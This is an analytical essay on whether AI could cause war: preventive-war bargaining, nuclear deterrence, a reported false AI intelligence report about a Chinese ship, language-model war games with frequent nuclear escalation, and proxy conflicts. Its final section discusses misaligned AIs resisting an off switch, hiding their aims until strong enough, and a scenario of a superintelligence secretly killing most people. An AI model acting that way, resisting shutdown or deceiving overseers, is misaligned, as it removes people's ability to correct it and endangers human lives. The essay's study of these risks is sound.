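Mazarr has a more basic objection to the comparison with nuclear weapons. Mutual assured destruction helped keep the peace because either superpower could still retaliate after an attack, so neither could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, both sides must be ready to strike first, before an uncertain deadline. This is a serious weakness because a state that waits a week to be sure of its information may miss its chance to sabotage a rival's AI, whereas a nuclear power that waits still has its missiles.

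Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to be much better at some tasks than others, so that no single moment would give one country complete dominance. He thinks discoveries would take years to test and turn into products. He adds that most reports on Chinese officials' views suggest they also see the competition as gradual. In the worked example, a gradual shift preserved peace. But AI researchers disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is coming, and a government could change its mind quickly if one seemed to have begun.

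### Whether AI could defeat nuclear weapons

The value of a lead in AI depends above all on what it could do against a country with nuclear weapons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect that the first state with superintelligence could easily neutralise any opponent. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that the advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He thought that better sensors would improve missile defence, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Others worry that AI could find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, or break into the systems that carry orders to fire.

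Fearon argues against this view in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He writes that a state could escape nuclear deterrence only with a first strike that removed the enemy's ability to retaliate or with a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation.

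An attack meant to destroy all of an enemy's launchers has to be extremely reliable. If the enemy has 100 launchers and an attack on each independently succeeds with probability 0.99, the chance of destroying all of them is only about 37 per cent. With a probability of 0.999, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. Failures in a real attack might not be independent, since one wrong assumption about the enemy's submarines could leave all of them intact. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could work out an attack's chance of success without any realistic test.

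The defender could also make the attacker's task harder. It could build decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and choose between plans by privately tossing a coin, whose result no intelligence could predict. If the attacker's missile defences became very good, the defender could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the attacker's country or hide them on the seabed. Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. An acquaintance of Fearon's suggested that countries could keep missile submarines in large lakes, out of reach of enemy ships.

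Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. This is why North Korea, with an economy far smaller than South Korea's, can deter an invasion by the United States. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed B could still deter A after A reached superintelligence, and both sides would lose far more than 10 in a war. Each of these would make an attack to stop A less attractive.

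His argument has limits, some of which he acknowledges. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons, though he considers this fanciful and thinks nuclear security would then be one of the lesser problems. He accepts that AI could help a country seize territory that its opponent considers less than vital. For example, improved targeting might help China in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan. Decoys and new submarines take years to build, as do new weapons, so a leading country whose factories had become far more productive might gain a temporary advantage before its rivals could respond.

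He also cites work by Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from many sensors to find every weapon may be too complex a problem for any computer to solve. Results of this kind usually concern the hardest versions of a problem, and an attacker only has to solve the version it faces. Even so, an attacker that accepts a good but imperfect solution risks retaliation against its own cities. For countries with large and well-hidden arsenals, Fearon has the better argument, but a small arsenal that is easier to watch could become vulnerable much sooner.

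Deterrence also depends on what leaders believe. In another chapter of the same collection, Karl Mueller warns that fear of a disarming strike could lead a state to attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, but worries that in an intense crisis each side might fear that the other will strike first, which could contribute to a war that neither government wanted.

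*My Empire of Dirt*, a November post by the programmer George Hotz (geohot, 2026), offers a popular version of the argument for war. Hotz accuses Anthropic of trying to create a singleton and predicts that an attempt at domination will lead to a third world war. He writes that AI will not improve fast enough to prevent the war and that not everyone will submit. He considers such a war better than a singleton that ended all violence by force. He also predicts that China and its allies would win a war lasting more than a year, because they can produce more.

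Hotz is right that the shift has to be fast enough to frighten a rival but slow enough for the rival to see it coming and act. He doesn't explain why the threatened states would fight before trying to bargain, and he says nothing about nuclear weapons. Industrial production might decide a long conventional war, but a losing nuclear power could escalate before its production failed. Hotz describes his blog as a home for "poorly researched ideas", and his post is better evidence that the fear has spread than that the war he predicts is likely.

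### Whether racing makes war more likely

In another chapter of the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between states more stable. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when governments cannot tell how capable their rivals are or what they intend. Similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. If AGI arrived sooner and governments could follow one another's progress, they would have fewer chances to miscalculate. AGI might then help leaders predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or new sanctions. Kreps imagines governments and companies building their own systems and agreeing on common ways to test them. She does not want the great powers to share a single system.

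Kreps's proposal requires rivals to publish test results and reveal how much computing power they use. She recognises that a state which did so might fall behind one that kept its work secret. A race makes this problem worse, because the closest competitors have the most to hide. In a chapter that takes the opposite view, Miles Brundage observes that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. He thinks the speed of the race makes an international crisis likely.

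Better information would prevent some wars, but it would not solve the commitment problem. In the worked example, B attacks because it knows exactly how strong A is today and will be tomorrow. Faster progress also makes the shift in power more sudden, which turned a peaceful outcome into a war in the example. Kreps's argument is therefore more convincing for a world where several countries advance together than for one where a single country is about to pull ahead.

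In an October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues dispute the idea that the United States must race to superintelligence. They note that in 2024 an official American commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and that President Trump has said that whoever wins in AI wins altogether. They object that at most one country can win such a race, and it might not be the United States. Racing could also provoke a war by making each side fear that the balance of power was about to change. Finally, neither country would win if racing led both to neglect safety and superintelligence escaped human control.

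They do not think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet. If they are right, an American race could turn China into the competitor that the United States was racing to beat. They recommend that the United States work on safety alone and with other countries. They also acknowledge that AGI might eventually help countries monitor arms control and make binding commitments. That would directly address the cause of preventive war, but the technology might arrive only after the most dangerous shift in power had begun.

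Two RAND papers use game theory to explain why countries might race anyway. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither defected than if both did. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries choose between a normal pace of development and a faster, riskier one. Both tend to choose the faster pace when the benefits of being first seem to outweigh the risks. If the risks seem greater, they may still race, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable.

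*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as rivals that can sabotage each other. In the first model, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes relations even less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as AI that escapes control. These models show which beliefs would lead to conflict, but their results follow from the payoffs the researchers chose, and they cannot show what leaders in Washington or Beijing believe.

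### Removing the reasons to attack

Mueller describes three broad ways to prevent an attack on AI projects: making it likely to fail, threatening to retaliate, and making peace more attractive. It is hard to threaten retaliation for cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations because the victim may not know who was responsible. In later work, Mueller and David Frelinger put more emphasis on surviving an attack.

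In April, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) set out this approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against its rivals' new military uses of AI. Their strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down. It draws on the Cold War practice of building nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, so that a government would not have to act in haste. Mazarr similarly recommends that countries disperse and protect their data centres and keep up with rivals' progress. He also recommends that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects.

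Promises raise the commitment problem again. Patell and Guest consider how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use superintelligence to threaten their survival. A public promise is normally somewhat credible because breaking it would damage the government's reputation. But a country that could dominate the world might not care about its reputation, and its voters might not punish it for breaking a promise to an adversary. Its intentions could also change if new leaders took office or the old ones became more ambitious as their power grew. And an aggressive government could behave well until it was strong enough to threaten others.

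Patell and Guest place more hope in measures that would make domination difficult or impossible, although some of these depend on technology that doesn't exist. The United States could begin one measure now by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how its AI models behave. A rival would then need some way to check that the military used the same rules. The promise would also have to cover private companies, since Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, as a sign of American state power.

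However, preventing an attack may not require complete trust. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is close to one, or that the United States would use one to destroy other countries. A modest increase in any of these doubts could prevent an attack, especially one that would risk nuclear war. A rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does, although the leading country would have to resist using its advantage in the meantime.

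Resilience, by contrast, prevents an attack without removing the fear behind it. Suppose A disperses and protects its data centres so well that B's chance of winning today falls from 0.4 to 0.1. War is now worth 90 to B, less than the 135 it can get from peace, so B does not attack. But B still expects to lose almost everything tomorrow. It may respond by racing harder or building more nuclear weapons, and it may see A's protected data centres as preparation for a bid for dominance.

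## Could military AI start or widen a war that no government chose?

A government that launches a preventive attack has decided to fight. Other wars grow out of orders that leaders gave for a smaller purpose, often because they believed something false. People still make each decision along the way, unless a machine has the authority to fire, but nobody decides on the war as a whole. Bad intelligence adds to the problem of private information that Fearon describes, because a government that acts on a false report can end up fighting a rival that has nothing to hide.

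### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that misidentified the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East as components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September, citing unnamed people who knew about it.

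A retelling, Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), traces the mistake to an analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees American commando forces. The analyst entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent the report out. The formatting made an unchecked answer look like a document that commanders were used to trusting, though it added no evidence.

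The military prepared to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and the other two said aircraft were already in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Officials called the operation off shortly before it was due to start, after a closer look at the report revealed the error. The Jerusalem Post credits an analyst with finding the error, while other accounts credit officials. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

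The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied any of this. It did not answer CNN's questions, and later that day a defence official told the Daily Beast that the military does not comment on "specific intelligence reports, alleged operational planning, or ongoing military assessments", as Ornedo (2026) reports in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to investigate. Their letter relies on public reports, and IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) points out that the material the senators released does not independently establish that the failures happened.

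One of the unnamed sources said the report "almost started a war." Biddle (2026) writes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the incident could have led to human extinction. Both descriptions skip several steps. American forces would have had to board the ship, China would have had to respond with force, and both governments would then have had to keep escalating when either could have stopped.

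Earlier incidents suggest they might well have stopped. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and inspectors in a Saudi port found none. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists, after intelligence officers picked the wrong building. Neither mistake led to war. But China had agreed to the inspection of the *Yinhe*, while a forced boarding in the middle of another war could have ended in a gunfight. If CNN's sources are right, it is fairer to say that the false report almost caused an armed confrontation with China.

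People misidentified a cargo in 1993 and a building in 1999 without a chatbot. AI changes how quickly such errors appear and how many there are. "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," one source told CNN. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make the US military an "AI-first" force. But different parts of the military use different systems and have no single standard for verifying what those systems produce, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). If analysts write ten times as many reports and the same number of people check them, more false reports will get through even if AI makes no more errors per report than people do.

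The senators' letter also cited reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, in Iran. The Decoder describes a similar failure, in which the US military used AI to pick thousands of targets and missed a note identifying one as a school. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led some of the Pentagon's early work on AI, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He added that targeting had declined as a career over two decades and that by 2017 he could barely fill the jobs, so the shortage of people skilled at checking targets predates chatbots. Errors like these kill people in wars that governments have already chosen, but they could also widen a war if a strike hit a country outside it.

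### War games with language models

In the ship incident, AI supplied false information. It could also give bad advice based on accurate information, and researchers have tested this by putting language models in charge of imaginary countries. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4, each run eight countries at once. Most of the models escalated suddenly and with no reliable pattern, according to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues. Some started arms races, which in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

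In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London describes a longer contest he ran with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games. Each pair played six, and each model played one against a copy of itself. In each game, the two players led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn, each player assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move and announced its own intention, which could be a bluff. Both then chose at the same time from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Moves at the nuclear level carried a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that escalated them by one to three steps, and only the player making the move knew that the escalation was unintended. A player won outright if its lead in territory reached a set limit.

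In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. Claude did so in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Players reached it three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because an accident escalated a lesser move by GPT-5.2. When one player made a nuclear threat or attack, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No player ever made a concession, even when losing badly, and the mildest move any player chose was to return to the starting positions.

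GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline, meaning a known final turn. It rarely used nuclear weapons and never won in games without a deadline, but it used them in every game with one and won three-quarters of those games. Payne suggests that training had made the model reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. He cannot be sure the deadlines caused the difference, because the games with deadlines also used different crisis scenarios.

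The game's rules are a good reason not to read these figures as forecasts. The side that escalated further won territory in proportion to the gap, so a player that held back while its opponent used nuclear weapons lost territory. The game also stopped at the deadline, so a nuclear attack on the last turn had no aftermath. A real leader who gained territory that way might then lose several cities to retaliation.

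The instructions also encouraged escalation. In every game about a shift in power, Payne found that the models reasoned that they should act before their chance disappeared, much as the theory of preventive war predicts. But those scenarios told them that the opportunity might not come again, so they were partly repeating their instructions. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games, and one side's intelligence briefing described the opposing leader as erratic and dangerously willing to take risks. Only models played, so the results cannot show whether people would have been more careful under the same rules. An earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Payne presents his contest as a way to learn how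 models reason, and he stresses that nobody proposes to let them make nuclear decisions.

In August, Jensen and colleagues published a simpler test. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several Chinese systems, recommended a single course of action for a real country in each scenario. In the crisis scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. Each model answered every version of every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

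Of the models tested, ERNIE chose a nuclear option least often, in 8 per cent of its crisis answers, and GLM most often, in 23 per cent. Both are Chinese models. Most of the nuclear options chosen were threats, and no model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 1.9 per cent of its answers.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so a difference between models cannot explain why it used nuclear weapons so much more often in Payne's. The length of Payne's games explains part of the gap. They lasted about 16 turns on average, and a player with a 1.9 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about a quarter of such games. GPT-5.2 used them in nearly two-thirds of Payne's games. The game's rules and the tension that built up over many turns probably account for much of the remaining difference.

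The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same crisis question five times, changing only the order of the options, a model gave the same answer all five times in 43 per cent of cases. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three models more likely to choose a nuclear option. Jensen and colleagues also cite another researcher's finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

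This instability makes it hard to predict what a model would advise in a real crisis. It is also dangerous because an officer who asks once sees one confident recommendation and doesn't learn that asking again might have produced a different one. None of these experiments measured how much commanders would defer to such advice. The ship incident offers a little evidence that they might act on it, at least when it arrives in a familiar format.

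### Nuclear command and the time to check

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States and China affirmed the principle together in 2024, as SIPRI (2026), a Swedish peace research institute, notes in a survey of military AI. These statements are not binding, and they cover only the final decision to use the weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI elsewhere in the system could give leaders false confidence in the information they rely on in a crisis. Even a president with sole authority to launch may depend on software to interpret the warning of an attack and prepare the options for responding.

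An invented example shows why time to check a warning matters. Suppose that on any day of a crisis the chance of a real nuclear attack is 1 in 10,000. A warning system detects every real attack but also raises a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. False alarms are ten times as common as attacks, so when the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is only about 9 per cent. Suppose officers have time to consult a second system, which also detects every attack and wrongly confirms only 1 false alarm in 100. If the second system confirms the alarm, the chance of a real attack rises to about 91 per cent, and if it doesn't, the officers can stand down.

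A government with only a few minutes to respond to a missile attack may have to decide on the basis of the first alarm. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles. AI could leave less time for such judgement by speeding up attacks on command systems, or by making each side believe the other can decide faster. A government that fears losing its weapons before it can respond has a reason to remove checks that slow its decision.

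The second check also has to be independent of the first. If both systems in the example use the same flawed model to interpret their sensors, the second will repeat the first one's mistake, and the chance of a real attack will still be 9 per cent even though the two agree. Something similar happened when the analyst used AI to format a report that AI had already got wrong.

Delegating the launch decision to a machine would remove the human check altogether. It could also deter an attack on a country's leaders, because the machine would retaliate even if they were killed. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems could be more credible because people had less control over them. With an automatic response, the government no longer has to convince anyone that it would carry out its threat. But the machine would also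 respond to a false alarm unless someone had the power to stop it, and keeping that power would make the threat somewhat less credible.

AI could also make an accidental war less likely. It could compare satellite images, radar tracks and shipping records quickly enough to expose a false alarm while leaders still have time to act. If it interpreted a warning in two minutes instead of eight, leaders could use the other six to call the rival government. It might also help analysts tell a military exercise from preparations for an attack. McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) expected the United States, Russia and China all to explore nuclear uses of AI. Their study for the US State Department, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, considers how the department could gain such benefits as well as reduce the risks.

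A government could use the time that AI saves to think for longer, or it could lose that time by shortening its deadlines to match the faster machines. Better monitoring also has a drawback, because a system that can confirm a rival's mobile missiles are still in their barracks can also help to target them. Chinese experts surveyed by SIPRI worry that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence and intensify escalation. The safest uses are probably those that check a warning without locating the weapons the other side relies on for retaliation, though the same sensors often do both.

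### How small wars could draw in great powers

Most research on AI and war concerns a direct confrontation between great powers. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that this leaves out civil wars, proxy wars and wars involving smaller states, any of which could lead to a larger one. They describe one route with a chain of four factors:

great-power wars = smaller conflicts × share with great powers on opposing sides × share of those that escalate × (1 − share of escalations that someone contains)

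Some invented numbers illustrate the chain. Suppose there are 60 smaller conflicts a year and great powers take opposing sides in 10% of them, or 6. If 5% of those escalate dangerously, there are 0.3 dangerous escalations a year. If governments contain 90% of these, there are 0.03 great-power wars a year, or about one every 33 years. If they contain only 80%, the rate doubles to 0.06, or about one every 17 years. This apparently small decline in crisis management has a large effect because it doubles the share of escalations that governments fail to contain, from 10% to 20%.

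Kempkey and colleagues give no such estimate, nor any estimate of the risk of great-power war. When they call an effect likely, they mean only that the risk would probably rise, not by how much. Only the first factor has a firm number. Researchers at Uppsala University counted 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since their records begin in 1946. That count includes fighting that killed as few as 25 people, and it includes the same war every year until the war ends, so the other factors would have to be yearly rates too.

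AI could affect several factors at once. If, in the invented example, great powers took opposing sides in 15% of the conflicts, 7.5% of those escalated and governments contained 85% of the escalations, there would be about 0.1 great-power wars a year, more than three times the original figure. Better crisis management could cancel much of that increase. If governments contained 95% of the escalations instead, the figure would fall back to about 0.03.

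Kempkey and colleagues explain how containment might weaken. They attribute the absence of a great-power war during the Cold War to careful management of a constant danger. Washington and Moscow could talk to each other, usually had hours to decide, and recognised each other's nuclear red lines. They also had imperfect control over the forces they supported, so a patron could disown its client's attack. Autonomous weapons could make such denials less believable. If a patron's drones, running the patron's software, killed the other side's advisers, the patron would find it harder to blame a reckless local commander.

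The Cold War is weaker evidence than it looks, both for and against a high risk of great-power war. If such wars started at a rate of 0.03 a year, there would still be a 28 per cent chance of getting through 43 years without one, so a peaceful record would not prove that the danger was low. The record was not entirely peaceful either, since a war between two Korean governments drew in Chinese and American troops, who fought each other from 1950 to 1953. Whether that was a great-power war depends on whether China was already a great power. Although it happened without AI, it is the clearest modern example of the process that the paper describes.

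The paper's current examples include the South China Sea, Sudan, and India and Pakistan. Six outside states are involved in Sudan, and Russian and American naval forces operate close to one another there. Kempkey and colleagues write that India and Pakistan now have opposing great-power patrons for the first time. That is doubtful, since the Soviet Union supported India in the two countries' 1971 war, while the United States and China supported Pakistan. The war ended within two weeks without the patrons fighting each other, which suggests that opposing patrons do not make escalation inevitable.

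Smaller wars could also make war between great powers more likely, even if none of them spreads. The paper models this second route by multiplying the normal rate of crises between great powers by the effect of instability elsewhere, and then by the share of crises that end in war. Disinformation about a distant conflict might make rivals trust each other less in their next dispute, and client states might switch patrons, as some governments in the Sahel have done. Armies can also test AI weapons in these wars and learn from their allies' experience, which could speed up an arms race. Whether that makes war more likely depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attackers or defenders. These arguments all assume that capable AI reaches smaller states and armed groups, and the paper does not predict when that will happen.

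Small wars could also lead to large-scale violence through terrorism. Kempkey and colleagues break the expected harm into the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds and the number of people it would hurt. If the first two each rose by half, to take invented figures again, expected harm would be 2.25 times as high even if each successful attack hurt no more people. They judge that AI will probably increase both by helping more people to plan attacks, but that practical obstacles to carrying them out will remain. Fighters also take skills from one conflict to another. Members of Mexican cartels have reportedly sought training in Ukraine, although the cartels' drone attacks had already risen from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, before those reports. So far, the human skills that have spread this way have not included knowledge of AI.

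An attack by a small group can also set off a war between states, as the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand did in 1914. A government under pressure to retaliate would have to decide quickly who was responsible, and a confident but mistaken AI analysis could lead it to blame the wrong country.

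## Would AI systems go to war with humanity?

A misaligned AI system with long-term aims might itself become a party to a war. It would have a stake in the outcome, unlike a system that misidentifies a cargo or recommends a nuclear threat. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's bargaining model to this case and argues that much of what keeps the peace between human groups would be missing between people and AI systems.

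### Why a bargain might fail

Goldstein considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with human ones, can predict and respond to an opponent's decisions, and are roughly as powerful as people. Such systems could launch cyberattacks or drone attacks, for example, but could not easily overpower humanity.

Such systems would need some way to act together. Goldstein imagines them starting with labor strikes at companies that employ AI workers, then paying for shared research, and later funding police forces and collecting taxes. They might not need a state, since rebels in civil wars often lack one. He is especially concerned about rebellions in countries with weak governments. One reader, commenting on an online introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, doubts that there would be a single AI side or a single human side. Goldstein replies that one AI, or several acting together,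 would only need enough power to compete with human states. His reply doesn't address divisions among people, some of whom might fight for the machines, as they do in one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories.

Disagreement about who would win could prevent a deal. In Goldstein's version of the model, war destroys a fixed share of the prize, say 20 out of 100. If people and AIs both think the odds are even, each side expects 40 from war and prefers any split that gives it at least that much. But if people are certain they would win because they cannot imagine a machine as a serious opponent, they will insist on at least 80. The AIs will still want at least 40, so no split of the 100 will satisfy both sides.

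Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such disagreement. Multiple-choice test scores are weak evidence of who would win a war. Nobody has fought this kind of war before, and some weapons that kill people would not damage software. Uncertainty alone would not cause a war, since both sides might be equally unsure, but people and AIs may also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. The AIs could try to correct human overconfidence by demonstrating their abilities. But this might ruin their chances of winning, as it might have for Japan in 1904, because people could respond by switching the AIs off.

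Even if both sides agreed on the odds, people would have reason to distrust a deal with AIs that were growing stronger. Goldstein expects AIs to grow stronger because models improve predictably with more data and computing power, sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and may increasingly improve one another. People would then have the same reason to attack early as a declining state whose rival is nearing a breakthrough, and AIs that foresaw the attack might strike first. Sudden jumps in ability would be the most dangerous, as they are between states, but the evidence for them is mixed. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2023 that many of these jumps disappear when researchers use measures that give credit for partial success.

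Goldstein treats AI as a single rising power, but an individual model may be most influential soon after its release, because its maker will replace it. Unless it expected its successors to share its aims, it would have little reason to wait until AI in general was stronger. It could therefore attack while it was too weak to win. Such an attack would be less deadly than a well-prepared one and might warn people of the danger.

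Some disputes would be about power itself. People might want an AI to accept an off switch, while the AI might want the right to improve itself. An AI that accepted the switch would become easier to defeat, and people who allowed self-improvement would strengthen a possible enemy. Even a compromise that allowed a little self-improvement would give the AI slightly more power, which it could use to demand further concessions.

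Goldstein's last concern is how far a war would spread once it began. He builds on the work of Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied how enemies limit wars without a formal agreement. Enemies tend to settle on obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. In the Korean War, for example, neither China nor the United States tried to conquer the other's territory.

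Goldstein models the choice of whether to limit a war as a game. If both sides limit the war, each gets a payoff of 0.4, and if both fight without limits, each gets 0.1. A side that fights without limits against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the restrained side gets nothing. Restraint is therefore the better choice only for a side that thinks its opponent is more than 50 per cent likely to be restrained too. Between human armies, shared customs and the fear of retaliation can create that confidence. But AIs may have no civilians or cities of their own for humans to spare in return, and their data centres may be inside human cities, so attacking them could kill many people.

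This explains why such a war might be terrible better than it explains why one would start. In the bargaining model, the more harm both sides expect from a war, the wider the range of deals they both prefer to fighting. If people and AIs both understood that they could not limit a war, they would have more reason to avoid one.

### Institutions that might keep the peace

Goldstein proposes a remedy for each problem. Better tests, war games and research into how models work would help both sides judge their chances in a war. Limits on the growth of AI, and especially on AI that improves AI, would slow the shift in power. People could restore boundaries by separating civilian from military AI systems, or even by giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. Goldstein also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal to publish a list stating the retaliation for each act of war.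 In his version, people might destroy a particular cluster of computers for each city that AIs destroyed.

Some of these remedies conflict. Goldstein wants AIs to reason more like people, so that both sides reach similar estimates of the odds, but he also suggests building AIs that think very differently from one another, so that they struggle to unite against humanity. A limit on growth would require rival states to stop racing. Goldstein also proposes making AIs citizens of democracies or giving them a democratic state, because democracies have rarely fought one another. But software can copy itself, and if a country gave every copy a vote, the copies could quickly become a majority of voters.

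His best-developed remedy is legal rights. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue that people and misaligned AIs would begin in a prisoner's dilemma, with each side tempted to destroy or permanently disempower the other. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies already can. AIs could then gain more from years of trade than from a war, and they would have something to lose. Salib and Goldstein think protecting AIs only from needless harm, as the law protects some animals, would do little to reduce that temptation.

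Suppose an AI would lose 10 by going to war but have an even chance of winning a prize worth 100. War is then worth 40 to it on average. If its owner can erase it at any time, peace may be worth almost nothing to it. If the law lets it earn 5 a year by trading for ten years, peace is worth 50, so the AI does better by trading than by fighting.

The same example shows how the proposal could fail. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 0.7, war is worth 60, which is more than peaceful trade. If people have less to offer and the AI can earn only 2 a year, peaceful trade is worth 20, which is less than war even at the old odds. Both changes are likely as AI improves, so rights would probably work best for systems near the human level and worst for the systems people have most reason to fear.

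The principle of comparative advantage doesn't show that a powerful AI would gain more by trading with people than by taking the land and energy they use. Under this principle, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, but it assumes that each side keeps what it owns.

Property would also make an AI more dangerous, since it could use money to buy computing power and hire people who won't ask what their work is for. The AI would have to trust the next legislature not to take its rights away, and people would have to trust the AI to keep obeying the courts once it could defeat the police. Companies obey courts partly because their directors can go to prison. Rights could still be worth granting if they gave weaker AIs a reason to cooperate during a dangerous decade, but they would not secure a permanent peace.

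### Winning without a war

Goldstein excludes AIs that are dramatically stronger than people. He compares them to humans who step on anthills, since the stronger side loses less by fighting as the gap grows. Another commenter on his introduction objects that this leaves out the main danger, which they compare to a natural disaster. They argue that nobody can negotiate with a hurricane, and that working out how to bargain with humans would be a small part of the ants' problem.

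Many researchers who expect extinction think this way. In *The Problem*, an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect superintelligence to follow quickly after human-level AI and to surpass people in every ability, including military ones. Two of its contributors, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, made the case at length in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A review in Arc quotes Yudkowsky's best-known explanation of why an AI would not need to hate people to kill them: "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else."

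One of the two endings of *AI 2027* shows what a sudden victory might look like. A superintelligence waits until people think they have solved the problem of controlling it, and it cures most diseases and ends poverty. By 2030, people are in the way of its factories and solar panels, so it secretly infects almost everyone with engineered diseases, kills most of them within hours and sends drones after the survivors. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) quotes this ending in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* as an example of a forecast he finds hard to believe. Such an attack would be violence on a vast scale, but hardly a war, because most of the victims would die without knowing they were being attacked.

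A war between AIs and people could last only if people couldn't simply switch the AIs off and the AIs couldn't quickly kill or disarm people. Both sides would also have to know they were in a conflict. An AI too weak to win would do better to hide its aims until it was stronger, and if people discovered those aims early enough, they could shut it down without a fight. A long war is therefore most likely if an AI reveals its aims before it is strong enough to win, but people notice too late to stop it easily.

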